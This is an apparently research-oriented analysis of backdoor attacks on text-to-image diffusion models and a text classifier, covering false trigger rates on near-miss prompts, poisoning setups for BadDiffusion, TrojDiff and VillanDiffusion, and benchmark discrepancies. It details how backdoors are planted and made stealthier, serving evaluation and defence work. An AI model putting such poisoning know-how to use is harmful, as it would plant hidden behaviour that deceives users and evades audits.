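Sorting prompts by LPIPS can find ordinary prompts that wrongly activate the backdoor, but ordinary prompts seldom resemble the trigger. An evaluator has to write inputs that resemble the trigger to test whether they also activate the backdoor.

Researchers use "specificity" to mean that only the trigger activates the backdoor, but some use the word for something else. Chou and colleagues say a BadDiffusion model has high specificity if it produces the target when the trigger is present, and Lin and colleagues also use "model specificity" for performance on triggered inputs. That is closer to what medical statistics calls sensitivity, the share of real cases a test catches. Specificity in medicine is the share of healthy people a test correctly clears, which is the relevant sense here. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image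 Diffusion Models* calls this property trigger specificity.

A model can score perfectly on the first kind of specificity and badly on the second. One version of SemBD, the attack in that paper, had a success rate of 100 per cent but also produced the target for 77.8 per cent of prompts that contained only part of the trigger. Another version had the same success rate but produced the target for only 3.0 per cent of such prompts.

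### The false trigger rate

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, proposed a "false triggered rate" for text classifiers. For an image generator $G$, take $n$ inputs $q_i$ that lack the full trigger, and let $J$ be 1 if the judge finds the target in an image and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{FTR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J\big(G(q_i)\big).$$

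As with the attack success rate, the evaluator should run a clean model on the same inputs and subtract its rate.

Yang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a classifier of film reviews, using the trigger sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". The full sentence worked on 96.0 per cent of reviews, but "I have watched this movie with my friends" worked on 94.4 per cent and "I have watched this movie last weekend" on 92.7 per cent. A third fragment, which mentioned only the cinema, worked on 39.6 per cent. A clean model gave the target label to 6 or 7 per cent in each case. The backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews by only 0.05 points, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

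Yang and colleagues inserted each fragment of the trigger into the same set of reviews instead of looking for reviews that already contained it. Few test reviews would contain any given fragment, and using different reviews for each fragment would make the rates hard to compare. An evaluator can do the same with a fixed set of image captions. Yang and colleagues also average the rate over the fragments, but here an average of 76 per cent would hide a range from 40 to 94 per cent.

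### Building the test sets

| Inputs | Example | What a misfire would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Captions of everyday photographs | Users can get the target without anything like the trigger |
| Part of the trigger | "latte" or "coffee" for "latte coffee" | One word is enough to activate the backdoor |
| Look-alike characters | A Greek omicron for an Armenian "օ" | The model, or software that cleans the prompt, treats different characters alike |
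| Synonyms and paraphrases | "pretty neko" for "beautiful cat" | The backdoor responds to meaning as well as spelling |
| The trigger in another position | At the end instead of the start | Position is not part of the trigger |
| Altered noise patterns | Half strength, or moved by a few pixels | The backdoor accepts approximate patterns |

The evaluator needs to know the exact trigger of the model under test. *PEPPER* uses a VillanDiffusion model whose trigger is "latte coffee", while *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists "latte" and "coffee" as separate triggers for that attack. A prompt that contains "latte" but not "coffee" is therefore a near miss for the *PEPPER* model, but it contains the full trigger for a model whose trigger is "latte".

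The best evidence is on partial triggers. In *Backdooring Bias ($B^2$) into Stable Diffusion Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) made pairs of ordinary words activate a bias, such as showing every professor as a woman. For each case, they generated 20 images from each of 300 prompts, and LLaVA, an open multimodal model, judged the images. The table shows how often the bias appeared in the clean model and then in the backdoored one.

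| Trigger words and bias | First word only | Second word only | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "professor" + "cinematic": female professor | 14.7% → 59.7% | 15.8% → 37.9% | 8.6% → 68.5% |
| "doctor" + "reading": dark-skinned doctor | 16.6% → 33.9% | 9.8% → 31.1% | 18.2% → 80.8% |
| "Chinese" + "eating": old person | 32.1% → 42.6% | 23.1% → 29.8% | 43.9% → 68.8% |
| "Einstein" + "writing": top hat | 7.8% → 13.4% | 5.4% → 6.4% | 6.9% → 47.4% |

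"Professor" alone raised the rate by 45 points, three-quarters of the full trigger's effect. "Chinese" alone gave a rate of 42.6 per cent, but the backdoor accounts for only about 10 points of that. Naseh and colleagues acknowledge the "professor" result as a limitation, though they don't consider it critical in most cases.

Zhai and colleagues saw a similar effect with the trigger "I love diffusion". Prompts with only some of these words still produced the target patch. They then retrained the model, adding parts of the trigger to clean prompts half of the time and inserting the full trigger in the wrong place half of the time. They report that the patch then appeared only when the prompt began with the full phrase, but they show only example images and don't measure how often this held.

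This model was meant to respond to the trigger only at the start of a prompt, so the trigger anywhere else counts as a near miss. *BlackMirror* instead puts the character "ô" in various positions to check that the attack still works. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether position is part of the trigger before counting any results.

The triggers for RickRolling in *Dynamic Attention Analysis* include the special characters "á" and "õ", which are common in Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker could activate such a backdoor by accident even if its false trigger rate were zero, because the prompt would contain the real trigger. An evaluator can estimate this risk by counting how often the trigger occurs in real prompts.

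*PEPPER* gives one example of synonyms activating a backdoor. A model altered by EvilEdit to draw a zebra for "beautiful cat" also draws one for "pretty neko" ("neko" is Japanese for cat). In a larger test with the trigger "mb pen", replacing words with synonyms left the success rate at 100 per cent. That result may not show that synonyms activate the backdoor, because "mb" has no obvious synonym and may have stayed in the prompt.

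Noise triggers need a different kind of test. Chou and colleagues have a "Shift" setting, but it moves the target image, not the trigger. An evaluator could instead add the trigger $\delta$ at a fraction $c$ of its full strength and plot how often the target appears as $c$ rises. To see why ordinary noise can't replace this test, measure how much of the pattern a noise sample $\epsilon$ contains by

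$$s=\frac{\epsilon\cdot\delta}{\|\delta\|}.$$

For ordinary noise, $s$ follows $\mathcal N(0,1)$, and adding the trigger at strength $c$ moves its mean to $c\,\|\delta\|$. Suppose the trigger raises 300 values by 0.5 each. Then $\|\delta\|=0.5\sqrt{300}\approx8.7$, and at half strength the mean of $s$ is about 4.3. With ordinary noise, $s$ exceeds 4.3 less than once in 100,000 samples. If the backdoor activated whenever $s$ exceeded 4.3, a test with 10,000 ordinary samples would probably never activate it.

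When a model repairs or denoises existing images, real photographs can also contain things that resemble the trigger. Chou and colleagues used a pair of eyeglasses as one trigger for a model trained on faces, so that model's test set should include photographs of people wearing real glasses.

### How SemBD measures it

SemBD's trigger is a meaning, not a string. In one case it is a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, however the prompt words it, and the target is an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. The attack edits the cross-attention layers so that 11 paraphrases of the trigger produce the same internal values as the astronaut prompt. A second loss term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps fragments of the trigger sentences at their clean values:

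$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{backdoor}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{reg}} .$$

With $\lambda=0$, the false trigger rate was 77.78 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 80.85 per cent on SDXL, a larger successor. With $\lambda=0.5$, these rates fell to 3.04 and 5.72 per cent, respectively. The success rate, measured on 100 new paraphrases written by GPT-5, was 100 per cent in all four cases.

The paper, published at the ICML conference in 2026, also breaks the false trigger rate down by type of prompt, with 100 prompts for each type:

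| What the prompt lacks or changes | Example | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subject | "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off" | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No action | "The cat near the backyard is with a tiny butterfly" | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| No object | "That kitty moved across the yard" | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| No scene | "A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly" | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two elements missing | "The cat is in the yard" | 0.0% | 2.0% |
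| Three elements missing | "A cat is sleeping on a sofa" | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similar scene | "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | People watching a kite at the beach | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When one element of the trigger is missing, the backdoor still activates at an average rate of 10.6 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 20.3 per cent on SDXL, more than three times the overall rates of 3.04 and 5.72 per cent. The overall rates are probably lower because that test built its prompts from the same fragments that the second loss term had trained the model to ignore. The prompts in the table were new, so their rates are a better guide to what users would encounter.

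The overall rates are also imprecise. Eighteen of the paper's 22 rates for different values of $\lambda$ are multiples of 1/329 after rounding, so the test probably used 329 prompts, and 3.04 per cent would be ten misfires. As $\lambda$ rose from 0.4 to 0.7 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rate went from 2.13 to 3.04, 7.29 and then 1.22 per cent. Such jumps suggest that training the same backdoor again could give a noticeably different result.

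The paper's conclusion that prompts less similar to the trigger generally cause fewer misfires holds for unrelated prompts but not among those most similar to the trigger. On SDXL, prompts without a subject were slightly less similar to the trigger than prompts without an action (CLIP similarity of 0.91 versus 0.93), yet they caused misfires almost three times as often.

### Where a trigger defined by meaning ends

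The prompt "A kitten stalked a moth across the lawn" could be a paraphrase of SemBD's trigger or a near miss. If it produces the astronaut, the backdoor's target, that counts as a successful attack if the prompt is a paraphrase, but as a false trigger if it is a near miss.

No cut-off in CLIP similarity separates full triggers from prompts with one missing element. The 100 paraphrases that counted as full triggers had similarities between 0.65 and 0.94, while those with one missing element averaged between 0.66 and 0.76 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The attack's theory also implies that there is no sharp boundary, since prompts with nearly the same encoding provably produce nearly the same cross-attention output. This helps paraphrases activate the backdoor, but it also means that a near miss close enough to the trigger must behave almost like the trigger.

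The choice of boundary between triggers and near misses can greatly change both the success rate and the false trigger rate. Suppose a backdoor fires on all of 100 clear paraphrases, 5 of 100 clear near misses and 60 of 100 borderline prompts. Counting the borderline prompts as triggers gives a success rate of 80 per cent and a false trigger rate of 5 per cent. Counting them as near misses gives 100 per cent and 32.5 per cent. Evaluators should therefore sort the prompts before generating images and report a separate rate for the borderline group.

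### What a test with no misfires can prove

If the true misfire rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misfires in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 1,000 prompts with one image each, $p$ is about 0.3 per cent. (The Wilson interval gives 0.38 per cent because it is two-sided and allows 2.5 per cent error at the upper end.) A service that generates a million images could produce up to about 3,000 unwanted targets, too few to show up clearly in the FID. To support a claim of fewer than ten misfires per million images, the evaluator would need about 300,000 images without a misfire.

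This limit assumes that the judge never misses the target. If it detects only 80 per cent of targets, the limit rises to about 0.37 per cent. The limit also assumes that the images are independent. If the backdoor misfires on particular wordings, ten images from each of 100 prompts are weaker evidence than one image from each of 1,000 prompts. With only 100 prompts, up to 3 per cent of wordings could still cause misfires, and the zeros in SemBD's table are compatible with a rate of about that size.

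The number of misfires a service should expect depends on how common near misses are, as well as on their false trigger rate. If one prompt in 10,000 describes a cat chasing a butterfly with no yard, a service generating a million images would receive about 100 such prompts. At SemBD's rate of 17.8 per cent, about 18 of the images would show the astronaut. That is far fewer than the 3,000 misfires that a test of 1,000 ordinary prompts can't rule out. Testing ordinary prompts therefore requires a very large sample, while a few hundred near misses of each kind can show how far a prompt can differ from the trigger and still activate the backdoor.

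### Why attackers and defenders care about near misses

Yang and colleagues point out that users who set off a backdoor by accident could make its existence public. Attackers can reduce this risk by choosing rare triggers. For this reason, *FameBias* (2024), an attack that manipulates the embeddings of trigger words, avoids words that appear frequently in text. A rare trigger makes near misses less common but doesn't change how the model responds to them.

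Attackers can also train the model on near misses, which are inputs that resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor, as in Zhai et al., Naseh et al. and SemBD. Such a model may pass a test that uses the same near misses but fail on others, so evaluators need to write their own.

*Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* argues that its Textual Inversion attack can't activate without the trigger, because the learned vector reaches the denoising network only when the prompt contains the trigger. The attack's near-zero LPIPS supports this, but the argument depends on the software recognising the trigger exactly. It would still be worth testing "beautiful cars" when the trigger is "beautiful car".

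Trigger inversion, a defence that tries to recover an unknown trigger from a suspect model, may find only an approximation of the real one. The evaluator should give the recovered trigger to both the suspect model and a clean one. If only the suspect model produces the target, that is good evidence of a backdoor, though not proof that the defence found the attacker's trigger. If neither does, the recovered trigger is of little use, even if it closely resembles the real one.

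Even a small error in reproducing the trigger, such as putting it in the wrong position, can weaken a repair. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model on normal images whose captions sometimes contained the trigger. The backdoor quickly disappeared when the trigger was at the start of the caption, where the attack had put it, but weakened only gradually when the trigger was at random positions.

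### How few attack papers report it

Few papers on image generators publish false trigger rates. Lin and colleagues list measures for nine attacks, but none covers inputs that nearly match the trigger. The SemBD paper compares its attack with six others on success, image quality and detection, but reports a false trigger rate only for SemBD. By contrast, Naseh and colleagues report separate rates for each half of the trigger and for a clean model.

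## Comparing BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion

Researchers judge these three noise-triggered attacks mainly by the MSE of triggered outputs against a fixed target image and by the FID of ordinary outputs. Even with shared measures, the attacks are hard to compare, because TrojDiff's MSE in the BackdoorDM benchmark is 7,000 times the figure in its own paper, and a BadDiffusion backdoor that works with one sampler can fail completely with another.

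### How each attack changes the forward process

BadDiffusion changes DDPM the least. Chou and colleagues keep the usual weights on the image and the noise, and add a growing share of the trigger $\delta$:

$$x_t^*=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0^*+\big(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,\delta+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon .$$

As $t$ rises, the mean of the noisy image shifts from the target $x_0^*$ to the trigger, until the image is ordinary noise with the full trigger added. In training, $\delta$ is a photograph from the dataset with the trigger stamped on it. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger alone to the starting noise and runs the unmodified DDPM sampler. That sampler has no step for removing a trigger, so the loss trains the network to output some of the trigger along with the noise, and the sampler subtracts both.

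TrojDiff also shrinks the noise. Chen and colleagues diffuse the target along the path

$$x_t^*=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0^*+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big((1-\gamma)\,\delta+\gamma\,\epsilon\big),$$

which ends at $(1-\gamma)\delta+\gamma\epsilon$. They call this a biased Gaussian, because its centre is a faded copy of the trigger instead of zero. The purpose is to keep the values roughly between -1 and 1, as DDPM expects. For a trigger blended into the whole image, they set $\gamma=0.6$. For a white patch, $\gamma$ is 0.1 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else.

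The two attacks therefore use triggers of very different strength relative to the noise. Where the trigger is white (a value of 1), the starting value in BadDiffusion is $1+\epsilon$, so the trigger is as strong as the noise. In TrojDiff, the starting value is $0.4+0.6\epsilon$ with the blended trigger, which is two-thirds as strong as the noise, and $0.9+0.1\epsilon$ inside the patch, where the trigger is nine times as strong as the noise.

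TrojDiff trains the network to predict only the noise $\epsilon$, so the sampler has to take out the trigger. Chen and colleagues change its estimate of the finished image to

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big((1-\gamma)\,\delta+\gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

This formula contains the trigger. In the paper's threat model, the user receives only the weights and runs the ordinary sampler, so an attacker who wants to produce the target would need a copy of the model or control over the user's sampling code. BadDiffusion requires only noise containing the trigger. TrojDiff's scores therefore measure a backdoor together with a matching sampler, which assumes that the attacker controls more.

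Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, generalise their earlier attack. They replace DDPM's weights with functions that depend on the type of model:

$$x_t^*=\hat\alpha(t)\,x_0^*+\hat\rho(t)\,\delta+\hat\beta(t)\,\epsilon .$$

In DDPM, $\hat\alpha(t)$ falls as $\hat\beta(t)$ rises. In score-based models such as NCSN, $\hat\alpha(t)$ stays constant and the noise grows until it hides the image. VillanDiffusion uses the same derivation for both, and for latent diffusion models, without modifying the samplers. The derivation also explains why BadDiffusion fails with DDIM.

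### Why BadDiffusion fails with DDIM

Suppose the network outputs $\epsilon+\lambda_t\delta$ on a triggered image, where $\lambda_t$ is the amount of trigger it adds to its noise estimate. For the sampler to stay on BadDiffusion's path, each step has to remove exactly the right amount of trigger. Inserting the path into DDPM's update and solving for $\lambda_t$ gives the value in Chou and colleagues' loss:

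$$\lambda_t^{\text{DDPM}}=\frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\approx\tfrac12\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

The same calculation with the DDIM update, which adds no fresh noise, gives

$$\lambda_t^{\text{DDIM}}=\frac{1-\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}-\sqrt{\alpha_t-\bar\alpha_t}}\approx\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

At step 500 of the standard schedule, the two values are 0.48 and 0.96. A network trained for DDPM therefore supplies only half the correction that DDIM needs. The image drifts off the path, and the network then receives images unlike those it trained on.

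VillanDiffusion builds this factor of two into the loss. In simplified notation, the network learns to output

$$\epsilon+\frac{2}{1+\zeta}\,h_t\,\delta ,$$

where $h_t$ is the correction for DDPM-style sampling. The attacker sets $\zeta=1$ for samplers that add fresh noise at each step, which the paper calls SDE samplers, and $\zeta=0$ for ODE samplers such as DDIM and DPM-Solver, which don't. (The names refer to stochastic and ordinary differential equations.) The framework covers both kinds, but a given model is trained for one of them. With $\zeta=1$ and suitable schedules, VillanDiffusion is the same attack as BadDiffusion.

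The VillanDiffusion paper contradicts this in one sentence about a test that varied DDIM's randomness. It reports that BadDiffusion does badly at the fully random setting and well at the deterministic one. The theory predicts the reverse, and the poor DDIM results in the BadDiffusion paper support the theory, so the two labels are probably swapped.

### What the original papers report

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned their BadDiffusion models for 50 epochs and tested each combination of trigger and target with 10,000 samples of triggered noise. At a poison rate of 10 per cent, the mean MSE was between 0.0026 and 0.0095. At 20 per cent, it was below 0.001 for every combination.

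The BadDiffusion paper concludes that a poison rate of 5 per cent is enough in most settings, but its own table only weakly supports this. At that rate, the mean SSIM ranged from 0.27 to 0.65. With the grey box trigger and the hat target, the MSE was 0.158, about two-thirds of the 0.241 for a model with no backdoor. When the model was trained from scratch for 400 epochs, 5 per cent was sufficient, with an MSE of 0.000003 for the same trigger and target.

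Chen and colleagues fine-tuned DDPM models for 100,000 steps. With Mickey Mouse as the target on CIFAR-10, the MSE was 0.000010 for the blended trigger and 0.000015 for the patch. With 100 steps of the altered DDIM sampler, it was 0.000022 for the blended trigger and 0.000058 for the patch. On 64 by 64 pixel CelebA faces, the four corresponding MSEs ranged from 0.00001 to 0.0006.

Their FID results include a clean model fine-tuned in the same way as a control. Fine-tuning alone raised the FID on CIFAR-10 from 3.18 to 4.60, and the two models with the Mickey Mouse backdoor scored 4.59 and 4.63, so the backdoor itself did not measurably worsen the FID.

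For VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 model for 100 epochs and tried seven ODE samplers in nine configurations. They report that a poison rate of about 10 per cent is enough for the attack to succeed. With the hat target, the FID was better than the clean model's at poison rates below 70 per cent, and only about 10 per cent worse at a poison rate of 90 per cent. They also claim the first backdoors in latent diffusion and score-based models.

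These results show that each attack can work under conditions its developers chose. They don't show how the attacks rank against each other, because the targets, triggers, samplers and training lengths all differ.

### BackdoorDM's common test

Lin and colleagues compared the attacks using the same dataset (CIFAR-10), target (a cartoon cat) and poison rate (10 per cent). They also included InviBackdoor, an attack with an invisible trigger, and VillanCond, the text-triggered version of VillanDiffusion.

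| Attack | Trigger | MSE | FID | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Grey box | 0.020 | 18.21 | 1.1 hours |
| TrojDiff | Blended Hello Kitty | 0.070 | 19.71 | 23.1 hours |
| VillanDiffusion | Grey box | 0.030 | 13.50 | 1.1 hours |
| InviBackdoor | Invisible pattern | 0.095 | 58.19 | 9.1 hours |
| VillanCond | "latte coffee" in the prompt | 0.001 | 28.81 | 29.4 hours |

They conclude that the attacks generally perform well and at a similar level. For comparison, when Zhang and colleagues' defence made a backdoor with a cat target on CIFAR-10 fail completely, the MSE was 0.361. BadDiffusion's 0.020 is 6 per cent of that and TrojDiff's 0.070 is 19 per cent, although we can't tell from a mean whether a few outputs missed the target completely or all of them were slightly wrong.

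Dividing by the failure score also shows that Lin and colleagues roughly reproduced BadDiffusion's original results. The original MSEs are 1 to 6 per cent of their failure scores, and the benchmark's result is at the top of that range. The benchmark's raw MSE of 0.020 is at least twice the original values of 0.0026 to 0.0095, but its cat target has a higher failure score than any of the original targets.

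InviBackdoor does worst on both measures. It optimises the trigger during training, with invisibility as an extra objective. In Lin and colleagues' settings, the pattern covers the whole 32 by 32 image and has a size limit of 0.2. Their text also lists it among the attacks with a grey box trigger, which can't be right if they ran it as designed. An MSE of 0.095 means that the backdoor often or partly fails, and an FID of 58.19 would make a user suspicious of the model even without a trigger, which is a poor result for an attack designed for stealth. However, this is one run at one poison rate, and a faint trigger may need more poisoned samples.

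VillanCond's FID and training time aren't comparable with those of the other four because it fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on captioned faces. Chou and colleagues define the poison rate as the share of samples that count towards the backdoor loss. VillanCond's rate is 100 per cent, but in the text-triggered version every sample also counts towards the clean loss, so the model still trains on all of the clean data.

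### Poison rate and length of training

Lin and colleagues also repeated the test at higher poison rates. Each cell gives the MSE and then the FID.

| Poison rate | BadDiffusion | TrojDiff | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 / 18.21 | 0.07 / 19.71 | 0.03 / 13.50 |
| 30% | 0.0000263 / 18.46 | 0.07 / 19.81 | 0.0000155 / 13.18 |
| 50% | 0.0000045 / 19.27 | 0.07 / 19.68 | 0.0000029 / 14.43 |
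| 90% | 0.0000025 / 26.54 | 0.07 / 19.28 | 0.0000020 / 21.36 |

When the poisoning rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent, BadDiffusion's MSE falls about 760-fold, while its FID hardly changes. One complete miss among 10,000 images would add 0.000036 to the mean, so none can have occurred at 30 per cent, where the mean is 0.0000263. VillanDiffusion improves even more and overtakes BadDiffusion, so BadDiffusion's lead in the main test holds only at the lowest rate.

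The main test's rate of 10 per cent makes them awkward to compare. In the BadDiffusion paper, Chou and colleagues report MSEs of 0.158 and 0.074 for the same nominal setting at 5 per cent (grey box, hat, 50 epochs), apparently from separate runs. Where the curve is this steep, a difference between 0.02 and 0.03 could be due to chance, and Lin and colleagues list only one random seed.

Much of the effect of the poison rate seems to come from how many poisoned samples the training uses in total. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 50 epochs at a rate of 10 per cent use 250,000 poisoned samples, counting repeats. Sorting Chou and colleagues' results for the grey box and the hat by this total gives a fairly smooth curve:

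| Poisoned samples used | Poison rate and epochs | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 5%, 10 epochs | 0.211 |
| 100,000 | 5%, 40 epochs | 0.073 |
| 100,000 | 20%, 10 epochs | 0.084 |
| 200,000 | 20%, 20 epochs | 0.0071 |
| 250,000 | 10%, 50 epochs | 0.0070 |
| 250,000 | 50%, 10 epochs | 0.0007 |
| 300,000 | 20%, 30 epochs | 0.0006 |
| 500,000 | 20%, 50 epochs | 0.00001 |
| 500,000 | 50%, 20 epochs | 0.00004 |

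The total number of poisoned samples predicts the MSE much better than the poison rate does, although the two results at 250,000 samples differ tenfold. A claim that an attack works at a poison rate of 5 or 10 per cent therefore means little without the length of training. VillanDiffusion's own 10 per cent test ran for 100 epochs and used 500,000 poisoned samples, twice as many as a 50-epoch run at the same rate.

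TrojDiff doesn't fit this pattern. Lin and colleagues suggest that its scores stay flat because it adds poisoned samples to the clean data instead of replacing clean samples. Chen and colleagues' training algorithm supports this, since with a fixed target every step processes a full clean batch and a separate poisoned one. Adding samples this way would keep the FID stable, because the model never loses clean data. It also means that "90 per cent" describes different training data for TrojDiff and BadDiffusion. However, this difference doesn't explain why the MSE is as high as 0.07.

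### Changing the sampler

Keeping the poison rate at its default, Lin and colleagues next changed the sampler:

| Attack | Sampler | MSE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDIM | 0.36 | 14.46 |
| TrojDiff | DDIM | 0.07 | 14.54 |
| VillanDiffusion | DPM-Solver | 0.14 | 15.78 |
| VillanDiffusion | UniPC | 0.14 | 15.78 |
| VillanDiffusion | Heun | 0.14 | 15.28 |

BadDiffusion's 0.36 equals the score for complete failure. Its FID also improved by almost four points, so a user who switched to DDIM for speed would get better pictures and disable the backdoor without knowing it was there. The result agrees with the theory and with BadDiffusion's own paper, where the stop sign trigger had an MSE of about 0.13 with three fast samplers, compared with 0.0095 under DDPM and 0.148 for a clean model.

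The 0.14 is surprising because VillanDiffusion was supposed to solve this problem. Lin and colleagues' settings list the solver type as SDE, which corresponds to $\zeta=1$, and their table gives no training time for the three fast samplers. They probably trained one model for DDPM-style sampling and then ran it with ODE samplers, which would likely explain the low score. If so, the attack was tested with a kind of sampler it wasn't trained for, and the benchmark has not tested VillanDiffusion's main claim.

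Even that doesn't explain why a VillanDiffusion model with $\zeta=1$ scores 0.14 where BadDiffusion scores 0.36, since the two should fail in much the same way. The identical FIDs for DPM-Solver and UniPC are also odd, because two samplers should rarely agree to the second decimal. To settle this, someone could train a second model with $\zeta=0$ and run both models with both kinds of sampler.

Lin and colleagues also attacked an NCSN model, with a poison rate of 98 per cent, and measured an MSE of 0.11 and an FID of 87.48, which they describe as worse than DDPM. The attack could have failed completely, because a clean NCSN model in Han and colleagues' tests had an MSE of 0.106 against a target image of a hat. Lin and colleagues' target was a cat, and a clean NCSN model's MSE against that image is unknown, so we can't tell from the 0.11 whether the backdoor worked.

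### Higher resolution

Lin and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.26 for BadDiffusion and 0.35 for VillanDiffusion on CelebA-HQ faces of 256 by 256 pixels, with a pair of glasses as the trigger and a poison rate of 50 per cent. Chou and colleagues had measured 0.0000167 for BadDiffusion on the same dataset and at the same poison rate, with a glasses trigger and a cat target. A clean model scored 0.385, so the VillanDiffusion backdoor in Lin and colleagues' benchmark hardly worked.

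Lin and colleagues suggest that high-resolution data may need more than their 50 epochs, and Chou and colleagues trained for 100. But shorter training is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The benchmark's run used 750,000 poisoned samples over 50 epochs on CelebA-HQ's 30,000 images, while Chou and colleagues' run at a 20 per cent poison rate used only 600,000 and reached an MSE of 0.0033.

The other settings differ more. Lin and colleagues trained with 4 images per batch and a learning rate of 0.00002, while Chou and colleagues used 64 images and 0.00008. Small batches make each update noisier. Something also seems to have gone wrong with the training in the benchmark, where BadDiffusion had an FID of 57.43. In the original, its FID was 7.51 and the clean model's was 8.43. The original test used the same image size, so resolution alone doesn't stop the attack.

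At high resolution, an attack may still need more training and reduce image quality more. For VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues trained on CelebA-HQ for 1,500 epochs. They call the attack successful at a 20 per cent poison rate, but the FID rose by 25 to 85 per cent. The choice of trigger and target also matters here. In the BadDiffusion paper, the glasses trigger with the cat target had an MSE of 0.0033 at a 20 per cent poison rate, while a grey box trigger with a hat target had an MSE of 0.066.

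### TrojDiff's constant 0.07

The benchmark's TrojDiff result is the hardest to reconcile with the original. Lin and colleagues used the same Hello Kitty trigger and the same $\gamma$ of 0.6 as Chen and colleagues, but measured 0.07 instead of 0.00001. Different pixel ranges could account for a factor of four at most. Too little training can't explain the gap either, because the benchmark's 500 epochs with 128 images per batch come to about 195,000 steps, nearly twice the original 100,000.

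A score that stays at 0.07 for five poison rates and two samplers suggests a systematic error, such as a target image that the code had scaled or cropped differently from the one in training. Running the ordinary sampler on triggered noise is another possibility, since Lin and colleagues' list of settings doesn't say whether they used TrojDiff's altered one. An evaluator with the images could narrow this down by splitting the mean MSE into two parts. If $\bar x$ is the average of all $N$ outputs, then

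$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{MSE}(x_i,y)=\text{MSE}(\bar x,y)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{MSE}(x_i,\bar x).$$

If every output has the same fault, the first part is about 0.07 and the second is close to zero. If 19 per cent of the outputs are black and the rest are exact copies, the first part is about 0.014 and the second about 0.056. Looking at twenty images would probably be enough to tell the two cases apart.

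Like the MSEs, the training times are not comparable. TrojDiff took 21 times as long as BadDiffusion, but Lin and colleagues trained TrojDiff for 500 epochs and BadDiffusion for only 50. Per epoch, TrojDiff took about twice as long. The additional batch of poisoned samples could explain this difference.

Training both attacks for 50 epochs, or about 19,500 steps, would create a different problem. Chen and colleagues found that a TrojDiff backdoor with horses as the target had a success rate of zero after 20,000 steps and 85.9 per cent after 50,000. If a fixed target image needs a similar amount of training, TrojDiff would fail an equal-epoch test that BadDiffusion could pass. It would be better to compare the time each attack needs to reach a given MSE.

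### Which gaps remain unexplained

The table sets the benchmark's results beside the original ones. All the scores are MSEs except in the last row.

| Test | Lin and colleagues | Original paper | Differences that could matter | Do they explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, DDPM, 10% poison rate | 0.02 | 0.0026 to 0.0095 | Target image | Yes |
| VillanDiffusion, fast samplers | 0.14 | Success from about 10% | Probably trained for DDPM sampling; fewer epochs | Mostly |
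| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ | 0.26 | 0.0000167 | Batch size, learning rate, epochs | Plausibly |
| TrojDiff, DDPM | 0.07 | 0.00001 | Target image, possibly the sampler | No |
| BadDiffusion's FID, 10% poison rate | 18.21 | 7.4 to 11.0 | FID software, target image | Unclear |

At every poison rate, BadDiffusion's FID in the benchmark is between 4.7 and 5.3 points higher than VillanDiffusion's. Both attacks had the same trigger, target and sampler, and their nearly equal training times suggest the same number of epochs. With $\zeta=1$ they should also have had essentially the same loss. If so, the attacks can't explain the gap. A gap this steady is more likely to come from the code, for example from a different starting model or numerical precision. Lin and colleagues praise VillanDiffusion for doing well on both FID and MSE, but they may be comparing two implementations of one attack.

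They also give no FID for a clean CIFAR-10 model under their own settings, so readers cannot tell whether an FID of 18.21 reflects damage from the backdoor or is normal for their software.

### What a fair comparison needs

All the attacks should start from the same clean weights and use the same target image. The evaluator should generate the same number of images for each attack and use the same pixel range and FID program throughout. Each attack's FID should be compared with that of the fine-tuned clean control, and its MSE with the failure score. Dividing each MSE by the failure score makes results comparable across target images, such as a hat and a cat.

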